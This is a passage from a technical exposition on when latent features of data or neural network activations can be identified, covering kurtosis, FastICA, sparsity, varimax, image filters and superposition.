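The second inequality holds because the numbers uᵢ² add up to 1, so their squares add up to at most 1. The sum of the squares reaches 1 only when one uᵢ is +1 or −1 and the rest are zero. The direction of greatest kurtosis is therefore the axis of a source. Forré proves the same for the absolute value of the kurtosis, which also covers sources flatter than a Gaussian. We can then repeat the search among the directions perpendicular to the axes already found, until only one direction remains, which must be the last axis.

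For two Laplace sources, each with excess kurtosis 3, the kurtosis at angle θ from the first axis is 3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). It falls from 3 on the axis to 1.5 at 45 degrees and rises to 3 again at the second axis. The same formula gives the other rows here:

| Sources | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace and Laplace | 3 | 2.63 | 1.88 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Uniform and uniform | −1.2 | −1.05 | −0.75 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
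| Laplace and Gaussian | 3 | 2.61 | 1.69 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Gaussian and Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the two features 60 degrees apart, which PCA could not recover, have strengths that follow Laplace distributions. In the whitened space, the feature directions are perpendicular, and each lies 45 degrees from both principal axes. The excess kurtosis is 3 along the features and 1.5 along the principal components, which are the two directions where it is lowest. Maximising kurtosis and then undoing the whitening recovers the original feature directions, at 0 and 60 degrees.

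Equal kurtoses cause no difficulty here, although they defeated the single matrix at the start. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, explain the difference with cumulant tensors. The fourth cumulant tensor is an array with one entry for every choice of four coordinates, just as the covariance matrix has one for every choice of two. If q₁, …, qₙ are the columns of Q, the entries for the whitened data are

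κ₄(y)ₐᵦ꜀ₑ = Σⱼ kⱼ qₐⱼ qᵦⱼ q꜀ⱼ qₑⱼ

where the four subscripts pick out coordinates of y. The corresponding sum for the covariance is Σⱼ qₐⱼqᵦⱼ, which is the identity matrix for every rotation. A matrix with equal weights doesn't reveal its axes, but a fourth-order tensor does, and its decomposition into perpendicular directions is unique as long as at most one of the weights kⱼ is zero. In two dimensions, u₁² + u₂² is the same all the way round the unit circle, and u₁⁴ + u₂⁴ isn't.

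The third cumulant tensor works the same way, with skewness in place of kurtosis. It is useless for Laplace sources, which are symmetric, but often informative for features that take only positive values.

### FastICA

For 512 neurons the fourth cumulant tensor has about 2.9 billion distinct entries, so practical algorithms avoid writing it down. FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja describe, works with projections instead. It first subtracts the mean and whitens the data, often discarding directions with very little variance to reduce noise. Then it picks a random unit vector w and repeatedly replaces it with

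w⁺ = E[y g(wᵀy)] − E[g′(wᵀy)] w

rescaled to length one, until the old and new vectors lie along the same line. Here g is the derivative of a contrast function G, whose average E[G(wᵀy)] serves to measure how far the projection is from Gaussian.

The FastICA update comes from Newton's method. At a maximum or minimum of E[G(wᵀy)] over unit vectors w, the gradient E[y g(wᵀy)] must be parallel to w. Solving for w with Newton's method would require inverting a large matrix, E[yyᵀg′(wᵀy)], at each step. Because the data are white, FastICA replaces that matrix with E[g′(wᵀy)] times the identity, which is trivial to invert. Unlike gradient methods, FastICA has no step size to tune.

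With kurtosis as the contrast, G(z) = z⁴/4 and g(z) = z³. Writing the update in source coordinates and multiplying out the cube, nearly everything cancels, and what is left is

uᵢ → kᵢuᵢ³

followed by rescaling. Each step cubes the coordinates, so the largest one quickly dominates. With two Laplace sources and a starting direction 30 degrees from the first axis, the angle drops to 10.9 degrees after one step, 0.4 after two and 0.00002 after three. Hyvärinen and Oja call this cubic convergence. These figures assume exact averages. With a finite sample the iteration settles just as fast, but on a direction that is slightly off. If the sources are Gaussian, every kᵢ is zero and the update gives the zero vector, so on real data the algorithm just follows sampling noise.

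A single run of FastICA finds one source. FastICA can find several one at a time by subtracting from w, after each step, its components along the vectors already found. Errors in the early vectors then carry over to the later ones. The symmetric version instead updates all the vectors together and then makes them perpendicular by replacing W, the matrix whose rows are these vectors, with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W.

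### Choosing a contrast function

Kurtosis is easy to analyse, but a few extreme values can dominate it. Suppose a projection of 10,000 samples is Gaussian with variance 1, except for one faulty reading of 20. That reading contributes 20⁴/10,000 = 16 to the average fourth power. The excess kurtosis rises from 0 to about 14.6, almost five times that of a Laplace distribution, so a search for high kurtosis would favour this projection because of the faulty reading.

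Hyvärinen and Oja recommend contrast functions that grow more slowly, such as

G(z) = log cosh z,  g(z) = tanh z

For large z, log cosh z grows like |z| rather than z⁴. After standardising to variance 1, log cosh z averages about 0.375 for a Gaussian and 0.338 for a Laplace distribution. The faulty reading moves the Gaussian's average to about 0.365, roughly a quarter of the way to the Laplace value. Another option, G(z) = −exp(−z²/2), levels off at 0.

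These functions have no addition rule like that of the fourth cumulant, so the kurtosis proof doesn't carry over to them. But the algorithm can still stop at the source axes. If w lies along the axis of source i, the coordinate of E[y g(wᵀy)] along any other axis j is E[sⱼ g(sᵢ)], which is zero because the sources are independent. The update therefore leaves w on the same axis for any g, provided that E[sᵢ g(sᵢ)] and E[g′(sᵢ)] differ, which they never do if sᵢ is Gaussian.

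A more principled measure is negentropy, the entropy of a Gaussian variable with the same variance minus the variable's own entropy. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive for everything else. For uncorrelated outputs of variance 1, the mutual information between them, which measures their total dependence, equals a constant minus the sum of their negentropies. Making the outputs as non-Gaussian as possible is therefore the same as making them as independent as possible. Negentropy is hard to estimate because it depends on the whole density, so Hyvärinen and Oja approximate it by the squared difference between E[G(wᵀy)] and its value for a Gaussian. FastICA's contrasts come from this approximation.

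Kurtosis also can't detect some non-Gaussian sources. Forré gives the example of a variable that takes the values +1 and −1 with probability 1/6 each and is otherwise zero. Its variance and its average fourth power are both 1/3, so its excess kurtosis is 1/3 divided by 1/9, minus 3, which is exactly zero, even though the variable isn't Gaussian. With two such sources, the excess kurtosis is zero in every direction and the kurtosis version of FastICA fails, although Comon's theorem still guarantees that the data determine the axes. The sixth cumulant, for example, still varies with direction, from −6 along the axes to −1.5 halfway between them. The condition for identifiability is that the sources be non-Gaussian, which is weaker than having non-zero excess kurtosis and includes even distributions with tails so heavy that their kurtosis is infinite or undefined.

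### Mixtures that include Gaussian sources

When several sources are Gaussian, only rotations that mix those sources with each other remain undetermined. For example, with one Laplace source and two Gaussian ones, the excess kurtosis along a unit vector u is 3u₁⁴, where u₁ is the component of u along the Laplace axis. This value peaks on the Laplace axis and is constant on any circle around it, so kurtosis identifies that axis but not the two Gaussian ones.

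Forré's results imply that every valid description of the data has the same number of Gaussian sources and the same directions for the non-Gaussian ones. Undoing the whitening maps the subspace perpendicular to those directions onto the span of the Gaussian sources' columns in A, so this span is also identifiable, even though the individual columns aren't. If a network layer had a few hundred sparse features and the rest were Gaussian, the sparse ones could still be identified, as long as all the features were independent and there were no more features than dimensions.

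In finite samples, nearly Gaussian sources behave much like Gaussian ones. In *Quantifying identifiability*, Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg let the sources approach a Gaussian as the number of samples N grows. Their results suggest that if the departure from Gaussianity shrinks at the rate 1/√N or faster, the data identify A only up to the product AAᵀ. That product is the covariance, the same information PCA uses, and it does not determine the rotation.

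### Gaussian noise

Real activations are unlikely to be exact sums of features. A more realistic model is

x = As + e

where e is Gaussian noise, independent of the sources but possibly correlated between neurons. Every cumulant of e above the second is zero, so the noise changes the covariance of x and leaves its third, fourth and higher cumulants exactly as they were. Forré proves that the directions of independent non-Gaussian sources remain identifiable under such noise, even if nothing is known about its covariance.

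Standard ICA algorithms do worse than this, because they whiten with the covariance of the noisy data. If noise of variance 0.5 is added in every direction to the earlier example of two Laplace features at 0 and 60 degrees, the feature directions are 78 degrees apart after whitening instead of 90. An algorithm that requires perpendicular outputs and maximises their total kurtosis then returns directions at about −5 and 65 degrees, and more data won't remove the error. If the noise covariance is known, subtracting it from Σ before whitening does remove it, as long as the search then uses fourth cumulants, which the noise doesn't affect. If the noise covariance is unknown, one has to decompose the higher cumulants without whitening.

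Noise also makes it harder to determine the sources' distributions. Suppose x is a fair coin flip, +1 or −1, plus Gaussian noise. We could call the coin flip the source and the rest noise, or we could call the whole sum the source and say there is no noise, since the sum is also non-Gaussian. Both descriptions fit perfectly and give the same direction, but they give different distributions for the source.

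Forré resolves this by requiring sources to be Gaussian-free, meaning not the sum of some variable and independent Gaussian noise. Every random variable splits into a Gaussian-free part and a Gaussian part, and the split is unique apart from a constant shift. The coin flip is Gaussian-free until Gaussian noise is added to it. If all the sources are Gaussian-free and the columns of A are linearly independent, the data determine the directions, the distributions of the sources (up to shift and scale) and the covariance of the noise.

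Most sources of interest pass this test. Laplace variables are Gaussian-free, and so is any variable with a lower or upper bound, which includes every feature whose strength can't be negative. Even when a source's distribution is known, the noise still leaves its value on a particular input uncertain.

### How much independence is necessary

Full independence is a strong assumption, and several results weaken it. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022) shows that A is identifiable from a single higher-order cumulant tensor if the sources' cumulant tensor of that order is diagonal, which can happen even when the sources are dependent.

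Ribot and colleagues go further by requiring only pairwise mean independence, which means that learning the value of one source doesn't change the expected value of any other, though it may change the spread. Two loudspeakers playing unrelated music through a shared volume control satisfy this condition, because a loud moment in one predicts a loud moment in the other but not the sign of the other's signal. They prove that A is still identifiable for typical sources of this kind. If even one source is not mean independent of one other, then in general no single cumulant tensor is enough to identify A. In their simulations, imposing full independence on sources that lacked it could make the estimates worse.

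The word "typical" matters, because non-Gaussianity is no longer sufficient. With fourth cumulants, for example, the sources' kurtoses must now all be different. Four coins show what can go wrong. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be independent fair coin flips, each +1 or −1, and let s₄ = −s₁s₂s₃. Any three of the four are independent, but together they are not. Now rotate them:

y₁ = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)/2
y₂ = (s₁ − s₂ + s₃ − s₄)/2
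y₃ = (s₁ + s₂ − s₃ − s₄)/2
y₄ = (s₁ − s₂ − s₃ + s₄)/2

The outputs are again +1 or −1, their product is again −1, and the eight possible combinations are equally likely. Each output mixes all four sources, but the outputs have the same joint distribution as the sources, so statistics of every order are the same with or without this rotation. This is also why Pavan and Miranda warn against assuming only pairwise independence. Checking the outputs for pairwise independence is enough when the sources are fully independent, but it can fail when the sources are only pairwise independent.

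Features for French and for Paris don't meet even the weaker condition, since French text raises the expected strength of the Paris feature. FastICA will still return a set of directions on such data. Hyvärinen and Oja note that when the independence model doesn't hold, these directions are the projections that look least Gaussian. Statisticians have long used such projections to explore data, a method they call projection pursuit.

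## Is sparsity the same thing as non-Gaussianity?

Comon's theorem assumes independent, non-Gaussian sources, whereas interpretability researchers usually assume that features are sparse. Any source that is exactly zero on some inputs but not all is non-Gaussian, and its kurtosis tends to be higher the less often it is active. The converse is false, since many non-Gaussian sources are active all the time. Sparsity without independence can leave the rotation completely undetermined.

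### The kurtosis of a sparse variable

Suppose a source s is active with probability p. When active it takes a value from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1, and otherwise it is zero. Then E[s²] = p and E[s⁴] = 3p, so the excess kurtosis is

3p/p² − 3 = 3/p − 3

At p = 1 the source is Gaussian and the formula gives zero. At p = 0.01 it gives 297, about a hundred times the value for a Laplace distribution. The source's standard deviation is then 0.1, so a typical active value lies ten standard deviations from the mean.

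It matters little whether the active values are Gaussian. Let s be any mean-zero source that is active with probability p, and let v be its value when active. Then E[s²] = pE[v²] and E[s⁴] = pE[v⁴]. Since E[v⁴] ≥ (E[v²])², the excess kurtosis of s is at least 1/p − 3, so any mean-zero source that is active less than a third of the time has positive excess kurtosis.

Features in a network often take only positive values, so their mean isn't zero. The simplest example is an on/off variable, equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its excess kurtosis is

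(1 − 6p(1 − p)) / (p(1 − p))

The table compares these cases with a feature whose strength follows an exponential distribution when it is active.

| Value when active | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3 | 27 | 297 | 2,997 |
| +1 or −1, equally likely | −1 | 7 | 97 | 997 |
| Always 1 | −2 | 5.1 | 95 | 995 |
| Exponential | 10 | 57 | 597 | 5,997 |

The on/off variable has an excess kurtosis of zero at p ≈ 0.21, where p(1 − p) = 1/6. An algorithm that relies on kurtosis can't detect such a source, but one that uses skewness can. The skewness of an on/off variable is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 1.41 at that point. Skewness is zero only at p = 0.5, where the excess kurtosis is −2, so the two are never both zero.

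Rohe and Zeng (2023), in *Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference*, prove that any variable with a finite fourth moment has positive excess kurtosis if it is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always. On/off variables need only about 79% zeros.

Real features may be only nearly zero when inactive. Suppose we add Gaussian background noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the source with p = 0.01. The fourth cumulant stays the same, but the variance doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, so the excess kurtosis falls by a factor of four, to about 74, which is still very far from the Gaussian value of zero.

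Forré shows that kurtosis is not a reliable measure of heavy tails, although people often describe it as one. If z is the variable rescaled to mean zero and variance 1, its excess kurtosis equals the variance of z² minus 2. It therefore measures how far the values spread from plus and minus one standard deviation, whether inwards or outwards. Sparse variables spread in both directions, with most values near zero and a few far out. An on/off variable is bounded, so it has no tails in the usual sense, yet its kurtosis grows without limit as p shrinks. Conversely, Forré mixes a uniform distribution on the interval from −1 to 1 with a 0.1% share of a Laplace distribution. The tails of this mixture eventually far exceed those of a Gaussian with the same variance, but its excess kurtosis is about −1.

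### Sources that are not sparse

Random signs, which are +1 or −1 with equal probability, are not sparse because they are never zero. They are non-Gaussian, though, with an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. If they are independent, the data therefore determine their directions, by Comon's theorem.

In the earlier example of two coin flips, looking for sparsity would give the wrong answer. Rotating the data by 45 degrees makes one coordinate of every point zero, and the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, the usual sparsity penalty, falls from 2 to 1.41. Minimizing this penalty over rotations would therefore select these axes, even though each of them mixes the two sources equally.

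Maximising the absolute value of kurtosis finds the correct axes, but maximising kurtosis itself does not, because kurtosis is −2 along the true axes and −1 halfway between them. ICA algorithms that allow for either sign can therefore recover dense sources that sparse dictionary learning would misidentify.

### Sparse data with no preferred directions

Now take a vector g of independent Gaussians, each with variance 1, and multiply the whole vector by a random length r that is independent of g:

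x = rg

Let r be 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Each coordinate of x is then Gaussian 1% of the time and zero the rest of the time, so its excess kurtosis is 297. Projecting g onto any unit vector gives a Gaussian of variance 1, so the projection of x has the same distribution in every direction, and every direction is equally sparse with the same kurtosis.

Rotating x doesn't change its distribution, because rotating g doesn't change g's. If we multiply x by an invertible matrix A and then whiten the result, we get x up to a rotation and a common scale, which still has no preferred axes. So we can't learn anything about A from statistics of any order that we couldn't learn from the covariance.

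This doesn't contradict Comon's theorem, because the coordinates of x are dependent. They are uncorrelated, but they are all active on the same inputs. Two independent sources with the same individual distributions behave differently:

| | Independent sources | Shared random length |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one coordinate active | 1.98% of inputs | Never |
| Both coordinates active | 0.01% of inputs | 1% of inputs |
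| Excess kurtosis along an axis | 297 | 297 |
| Excess kurtosis at 45 degrees | 148.5 | 297 |

A scatter plot of the independent sources looks like a cross, with nearly all the active points on the axes. If the sources instead share a length, the plot is a round cloud with many points at the origin.

The counterexample also works without exact zeros. For any r that varies, the excess kurtosis is 3E[r⁴]/(E[r²])² − 3, which is positive and the same in every direction. A Laplace variable, for instance, is a Gaussian with an exponentially distributed variance. If the coordinates have independent variances, they are independent Laplace sources and we can identify them. When all the coordinates share one variance, we can no longer identify them, even though each is still a Laplace variable.

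High kurtosis along a direction therefore shows that the direction is special only if kurtosis differs from one direction to another. When data vectors vary a lot in length, that variation alone gives every direction heavy tails. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length removes this variation, but it also changes the linear mixture.

Some forms of dependence between sources don't prevent their recovery. Suppose exactly one source is active on each input. The sources are dependent, since activity in one rules out activity in the others, but all the points lie on the source axes. Rohe and Zeng study such data for networks in which each member belongs to one group. They show that a rotation towards sparsity can recover the groups if the analyst doesn't subtract the mean first. Subtracting it would make the sources correlated, and the axes would no longer be perpendicular after whitening.

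### Why mixtures of sparse sources look Gaussian

Even when every source is extremely sparse, a typical projection of the data may look almost Gaussian. Take m independent sources, each with variance 1 and excess kurtosis k, and add them with equal weights of 1/√m, so that the sum also has variance 1. By the rule for fourth cumulants, the excess kurtosis of the sum is

m × (1/√m)⁴ × k = k/m

Mixing 100 sources that each have an excess kurtosis of 297 gives a mixture with an excess kurtosis of about 3, the same as a Laplace distribution. Mixing 1,000 of them gives 0.3, and a histogram of that mixture would be hard to tell by eye from a bell curve.

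For the sources in the first formula, k is close to 3/p when p is small, so the mixture has an excess kurtosis of about 3/(pm), where pm is the average number of sources active at once. The mixture therefore looks more Gaussian when more sources are active together. For example, a mixture of 512 sources, each active on 1% of inputs, has about five active at a time and an excess kurtosis of 0.58.

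Mixing reduces skewness more slowly than excess kurtosis. When m sources are mixed with equal positive weights, skewness shrinks by a factor of √m and excess kurtosis by a factor of m. For example, mixing 100 on/off sources with p = 0.01 reduces the excess kurtosis from 95 to 0.95 and the skewness from 9.8 to 0.98. If the weights have both signs, the skewnesses partly cancel.

A random direction weights the sources unequally. In the whitened space of n sources, its average excess kurtosis is 3k/(n + 2), which for 512 sources with k = 297 is about 1.7. The value along a source axis is more than 170 times larger. About a quarter of that on-axis value remains at 45 degrees from the axis, and almost none at 80 degrees. Since nearly all directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to any given source, a search that starts from a random direction has very little kurtosis to guide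 it.

A single neuron that mixes many features can therefore have a nearly Gaussian histogram even if the features are very sparse, so looking at neurons one at a time is a poor way to tell whether the features are identifiable.

### Simple structure and varimax

Psychologists argued about this problem decades before engineers studied ICA. In the 1930s, Louis Leon Thurstone and others developed factor analysis, which uses a few hidden factors to describe a large table of measurements, such as the answers to many test questions. If two factors are enough to summarise an exam, well-chosen axes might place the language questions along one axis and the mathematics questions along the other. But rotating the axes doesn't change how well the two factors fit the answers, so critics, including Charles Spearman, objected that the choice of axes was arbitrary. In 1956 Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin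 showed that in a Gaussian factor model the data cannot determine the rotation.

Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that leaves the fewest non-zero entries in each row of the factor table. He called this simple structure, and wrote that it met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians". To check a solution, he plotted the factors in pairs. A convincing plot had most of its points in two streaks radiating from the origin, many points near the origin, and few anywhere else. The streaks correspond to the cross produced by independent sparse sources. He also showed a plot with points spread evenly inside a circle, which corresponds to data with no preferred directions, and remarked that it would be unconvincing wherever the axes were placed. The preprint of the varimax paper, Rohe and Zeng (2020), quotes his five criteria in full and his footnote saying that he never tried to interpret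 a result without first inspecting these plots.

Thurstone rotated his factors by hand. In 1958 Henry Kaiser published varimax, which turns the choice into an optimisation problem. Let U be a table with n rows whose columns are the principal components, each scaled to length one. Varimax looks for the rotation R that maximises

Σⱼ [ (1/n) Σᵢ (UR)ᵢⱼ⁴ − ( (1/n) Σᵢ (UR)ᵢⱼ² )² ]

where i runs over the rows and j over the columns. Rotation doesn't change the lengths of the columns, so the second term is constant and varimax simply maximises the sum of the fourth powers. For a single point on the unit circle this sum is

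x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = 1 − 2x₁²x₂²

and it is greatest when one of the coordinates is zero. For a whole data set with mean zero, it is the total kurtosis of the rotated components, up to constants. Kaiser was thus maximising an ICA contrast function more than thirty years before Comon's paper.

Textbooks nevertheless kept presenting rotation as an aid to interpretation that could not be statistical inference. They said that the data can't determine the rotation, but that rotated factors are often easier to understand. Rohe and Zeng argue that the textbooks were wrong to conclude that the data can't determine the rotation just because no rotation improves the fit. Scaling the principal components to equal length is a form of whitening, so if the factors are uncorrelated, only a rotation remains unknown.

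With unlimited data, a short argument shows that varimax finds this rotation. Suppose the true factors are independent, with variance 1 and positive excess kurtoses k₁, …, kₙ, and let R now be the rotation from the true factors to the estimated ones. The total excess kurtosis of the estimated factors is

Σⱼ Σₗ Rⱼₗ⁴ kₗ

As in the proof for a single direction, this is greatest only when each column of R has one non-zero entry, that is, when the estimated factors are the true ones up to order and sign.

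Rohe and Zeng's main theorem extends this to finite, noisy tables, which may consist mostly of zeros. As the numbers of rows and columns grow together, the estimated factor values converge to the true ones in every row, under some further conditions on the tails of the distributions and the density of the table. Sufficiently sparse factors have positive excess kurtosis, so when Thurstone checked visually for sparsity, he was in effect also checking a condition under which varimax works.

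The theorem requires positive excess kurtosis, so varimax has the weakness described above for random signs. Rohe and Zeng note that varimax can fail for on/off factors that are active between about 21% and 79% of the time, and that other rotations from the ICA literature would remove this restriction. Scaling also matters, because many statistics packages multiply each principal component by the square root of its eigenvalue before rotating. This undoes the whitening and can make independent factors look as if their axes were not perpendicular.

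Rohe and Zeng applied the method to citations among 22,688 academic journals. Plots of the principal components showed streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax rotated them into line. With ten factors, the axes corresponded to broad fields such as medicine, economics and geology. The factors were strongly lopsided, with a median skewness of 8.1, about that of an on/off variable active 1.5% of the time. With 50 factors, one covered both probability and statistics, and with 100, each subject had its own. The true factors here are unknown, so the evidence that the method found them is that the groups make sense.

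In a discussion published with Rohe and Zeng's paper, the statistician Marianna Pensky simulated tables from two independent factors with known values and no noise. When the excess kurtosis was 6, the average error fell from 0.17 with 100 rows to 0.08 with 500. When it was 0.25, the error fell only from 0.34 to 0.30. Adding a fair amount of noise to the higher-kurtosis data raised the error less at 500 rows, where it was 0.17, down from 0.36 with 100. Positive kurtosis makes the factors identifiable in principle, but in these experiments a small kurtosis was as serious a problem as noise.

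The theorem doesn't cover correlated factors. Kaiser believed they caused little trouble in practice, because in 40 or 50 studies the results of his simple procedure had an average correlation of 0.99 with those of his more elaborate procedure for correlated factors. But the two procedures could agree without either recovering the true factors.

### Edges in natural images

Photographs let us compare second-order and higher-order methods visually. A small patch of an image is a vector of pixel brightnesses, so each direction a method finds in this space is also a small image. Researchers call a direction a filter when they use it to analyse a patch and a basis function when they use it to build one. We can also compare these directions with neurons in the primary visual cortex, many of which respond to an edge or bar with a particular position, orientation and width.

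Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, first applied PCA to patches of photographs, each 8 by 8 pixels. The components were waves that extended across the whole patch, ordered roughly from coarse to fine. Few resembled the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex. The components looked identical when Olshausen and Field replaced the photographs with random noise that had the same energy at each spatial frequency but scrambled phases.

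The covariance of two pixels in a natural image depends mainly on the distance and direction between them, and hardly at all on where they are in the patch, so the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are approximately waves. An edge is a combination of waves of many frequencies whose phases line up at one place, and the covariance contains no information about this alignment. Scrambling the phases destroys every edge but leaves the covariance almost unchanged.

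Olshausen and Field then turned to sparse dictionary learning, with a penalty on the coefficients a₁, a₂, …, of the form

λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

where σ is a scale and S is a function such as log(1 + x²) or |x|. The method first passed a test on artificial images composed of known sparse elements, which it recovered even when the elements weren't perpendicular.

For the main experiment, they trained 192 basis functions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, filtered beforehand to even out most of the differences in variance between spatial frequencies. After about 400,000 patches, the great majority of the basis functions were small, oriented, edge-like patterns at different positions and scales, much like the preferred patterns of cells in the visual cortex. The average kurtosis of the coefficients was 20, compared with 7 for a random dictionary under the same penalty.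 All three penalty functions they tried gave similar results, so the edge-like patterns did not depend on a particular definition of sparsity.

ICA produces much the same filters without an explicit sparsity penalty. Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski applied it to natural images in 1997 and obtained localised edge filters, which *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* describes as comparable to Olshausen and Field's. Independence and sparsity select similar directions here because the coefficients of edge filters are strongly sparse, but they would select different directions if the sources were dense, as random signs are.

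According to *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis*, maximising kurtosis produces filters similar to those of cells in the visual cortex, but the neuroscientist Dario Ringach found important differences between ICA filters and the cells he recorded in macaques. *Natural Image Coding in V1* compared PCA and ICA on colour images and found that only the ICA filters were localised and oriented, but that this gave them no clear advantage in removing redundancy or coding the images efficiently. A shared random length may be part of the explanation, because patches differ in contrast and higher contrast enlarges the responses of all filters together. This creates heavy tails that no choice of axes can explain.

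Similar filters appear in networks trained for a different purpose. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) compared the first-layer filters of AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to classify the labelled photographs in ImageNet, with filters obtained by applying ICA and PCA to 64 by 64 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs. The AlexNet and ICA filters were mostly localised edges and stripes, while the PCA filters again extended across the whole patch.

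Ricci and colleagues also tracked the excess kurtosis of the first-layer responses in three convolutional networks during training. It began close to zero, as expected from filters pointing in random directions. Between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps it rose sharply and then levelled off. Snapshots of AlexNet's filters show edge patterns emerging over the same period.

The networks were trained to classify images, which didn't directly reward kurtosis. The timing is consistent with non-Gaussian structure guiding what the first layer learns, but it doesn't establish this. Edge filters respond sparsely to photographs regardless of how the filters were learned, so a network that learned them only because they help distinguish objects would show the same rise in kurtosis.

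## Can features be identified when they outnumber the dimensions?

Most of the results so far assume that A has no more columns than rows, which is false under superposition. We can usually still identify the feature directions from either the independence or the sparsity of the features, but no linear map can recover the feature strengths, and standard ICA no longer works.

### Why whitening and ICA fail

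When A is square, whitening makes the feature directions perpendicular, so only a rotation remains unknown. When A has n columns and only d < n rows, the whitened matrix à = Σ^(−1/2)A still satisfies

ÃÃᵀ = I

but this now means only that the rows of à are perpendicular. The n columns can't be, since d dimensions have room for only d perpendicular directions.

A linear map W that recovers the sources must satisfy WA = I. No such W exists when n > d, because WA has rank at most d and the n-by-n identity has rank n. The best linear estimate of a source with variance 1 is ãᵢᵀy, where ãᵢ is its column in Ã and y is the whitened data. If the sources are uncorrelated, this estimate accounts for a fraction ‖ãᵢ‖² of the source's variance. These fractions sum to d, so they average d/n. With 768 dimensions and 16,384 features, the average is 4.7%, and no linear readout can recover the rest of each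 feature's variance.

PCA returns at most d directions, because Σ has only d perpendicular eigenvectors. ICA, which aims to make its outputs independent, also returns at most d. It can't make them all independent when more than d non-Gaussian features lie along different lines. By the Darmois-Skitovich theorem, independent outputs can't share a non-Gaussian source, so each feature's direction would have to be perpendicular to all but one of the d rows of the unmixing matrix, and only d lines meet that condition. ICA still returns directions, but they are perpendicular after whitening, unlike the features' directions.

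### Counting equations and unknowns

A direction in 768 dimensions has 767 unknowns, so 16,384 feature directions have about 12.6 million. The table gives the number of distinct statistics of each order.

| Statistics | Distinct entries |
|---|---|
| Covariance | 295,296 |
| Third-order cumulants | 75.8 million |
| Fourth-order cumulants | 14.6 billion |

For a square matrix, the covariance supplies about half as many equations as there are unknowns. Here it supplies about 2%. The fourth-order cumulants supply more than a thousand equations for every unknown direction parameter. (Each order also brings in 16,384 unknown source cumulants, too few to change the comparison.)

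Higher-order statistics could therefore contain enough information to identify the features, but counting equations doesn't prove that they do, because some equations may follow from others. Many do when the features are arranged symmetrically.

### Three features in a plane

Take three independent on/off features, each active with probability p, whose directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane:

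a₁ = (1, 0),  a₂ = (−0.5, 0.866),  a₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Elhage and colleagues argue that this triangle is the best way to represent three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions.

The data fall on only seven distinct points. If one feature is active, x equals that feature's direction vector. If two are active, x lies opposite the third, since a₁ + a₂ = −a₃. If none or all three are active, x is zero. For p = 0.1, 73% of the data lie at the origin, 8.1% at each of the three single-feature points, and 0.9% at each of the three points opposite them. In a plot, the six nonzero points form a hexagon whose corners alternate between high and low probability, so the features are easy to pick out as the high-probability corners.

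To find which statistics contain this information, we can project the data onto a direction at angle θ from a₁. Cumulants add over independent sources, so the m-th cumulant of the projection is

κₘ(θ) = κₘ [cosᵐ(θ) + cosᵐ(θ − 120°) + cosᵐ(θ − 240°)]

where κₘ without an argument is the m-th cumulant of a single feature. Working out the sums gives

κ₂(θ) = 1.5 κ₂
κ₃(θ) = 0.75 cos(3θ) κ₃
κ₄(θ) = 1.125 κ₄

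The variance is the same in every direction, as in the earlier example with this geometry. The fourth cumulant is too, so kurtosis can't distinguish the features from any other direction. But the third cumulant varies, and it peaks at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, exactly at the features. For p = 0.1 the values are:

| Direction | Variance | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (a feature) | 0.135 | 1.09 | 2.56 |
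| 15° | 0.135 | 0.77 | 2.56 |
| 30° | 0.135 | 0 | 2.56 |
| 60° (opposite a feature) | 0.135 | −1.09 | 2.56 |

An excess kurtosis of 2.56 is close to that of a Laplace distribution, so the data are clearly non-Gaussian. Kurtosis-based FastICA would still return an arbitrary pair of perpendicular axes.

This follows from the triangle's symmetry. Written as a sum of cosines, cosᵐ(θ) contains only the frequencies m, m − 2, m − 4 and so on. Adding three copies 120 degrees apart cancels every frequency that isn't a multiple of three. Order four has frequencies 0, 2 and 4, so only the constant remains. Order three has frequencies 1 and 3, so frequency 3 remains.

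Which cumulant is informative therefore depends on how the features are arranged. Elhage and colleagues' small networks also learned to place five features at the corners of a regular pentagon. In this arrangement, the cumulants can vary with direction only at angular frequencies that are multiples of five, so the skewness is zero in every direction, the kurtosis is constant, and the fifth cumulant is the first that varies.

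Identification also depends on the distribution of the features. If each of the three features in the triangle is active half the time, its distribution is symmetric about its mean and all its odd cumulants are zero. The sixth cumulant is then the lowest-order cumulant that varies with direction, and it varies by only a tenth of its average value either way.

In *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026) study this effect for any number q of symmetric sources whose lines are equally spaced in a plane. No cumulant of order below 2q depends on how the arrangement is rotated. With ten sources, each with an excess kurtosis of 4, every projection has an excess kurtosis of 0.6, but the first cumulant that depends on the rotation is the twentieth. Finding the rotation to within 4.5 degrees three times out of four would take at least 60 million observations, even if everything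 else about the model were known.

Equal spacing is a special case. If one of the three features moves by a few degrees, the kurtosis of the whitened data does vary with direction.

### Identification from independence

Independence is still enough to identify the features' directions when the features outnumber the dimensions. Forré proves that if the sources are independent and non-Gaussian and no two columns of A lie along the same line, the data determine every column up to order, sign and scale. This holds for any number of columns and, as in the square case, with or without Gaussian noise. The three-feature example meets these conditions for every p strictly between 0 and 1, including p = 0.5.

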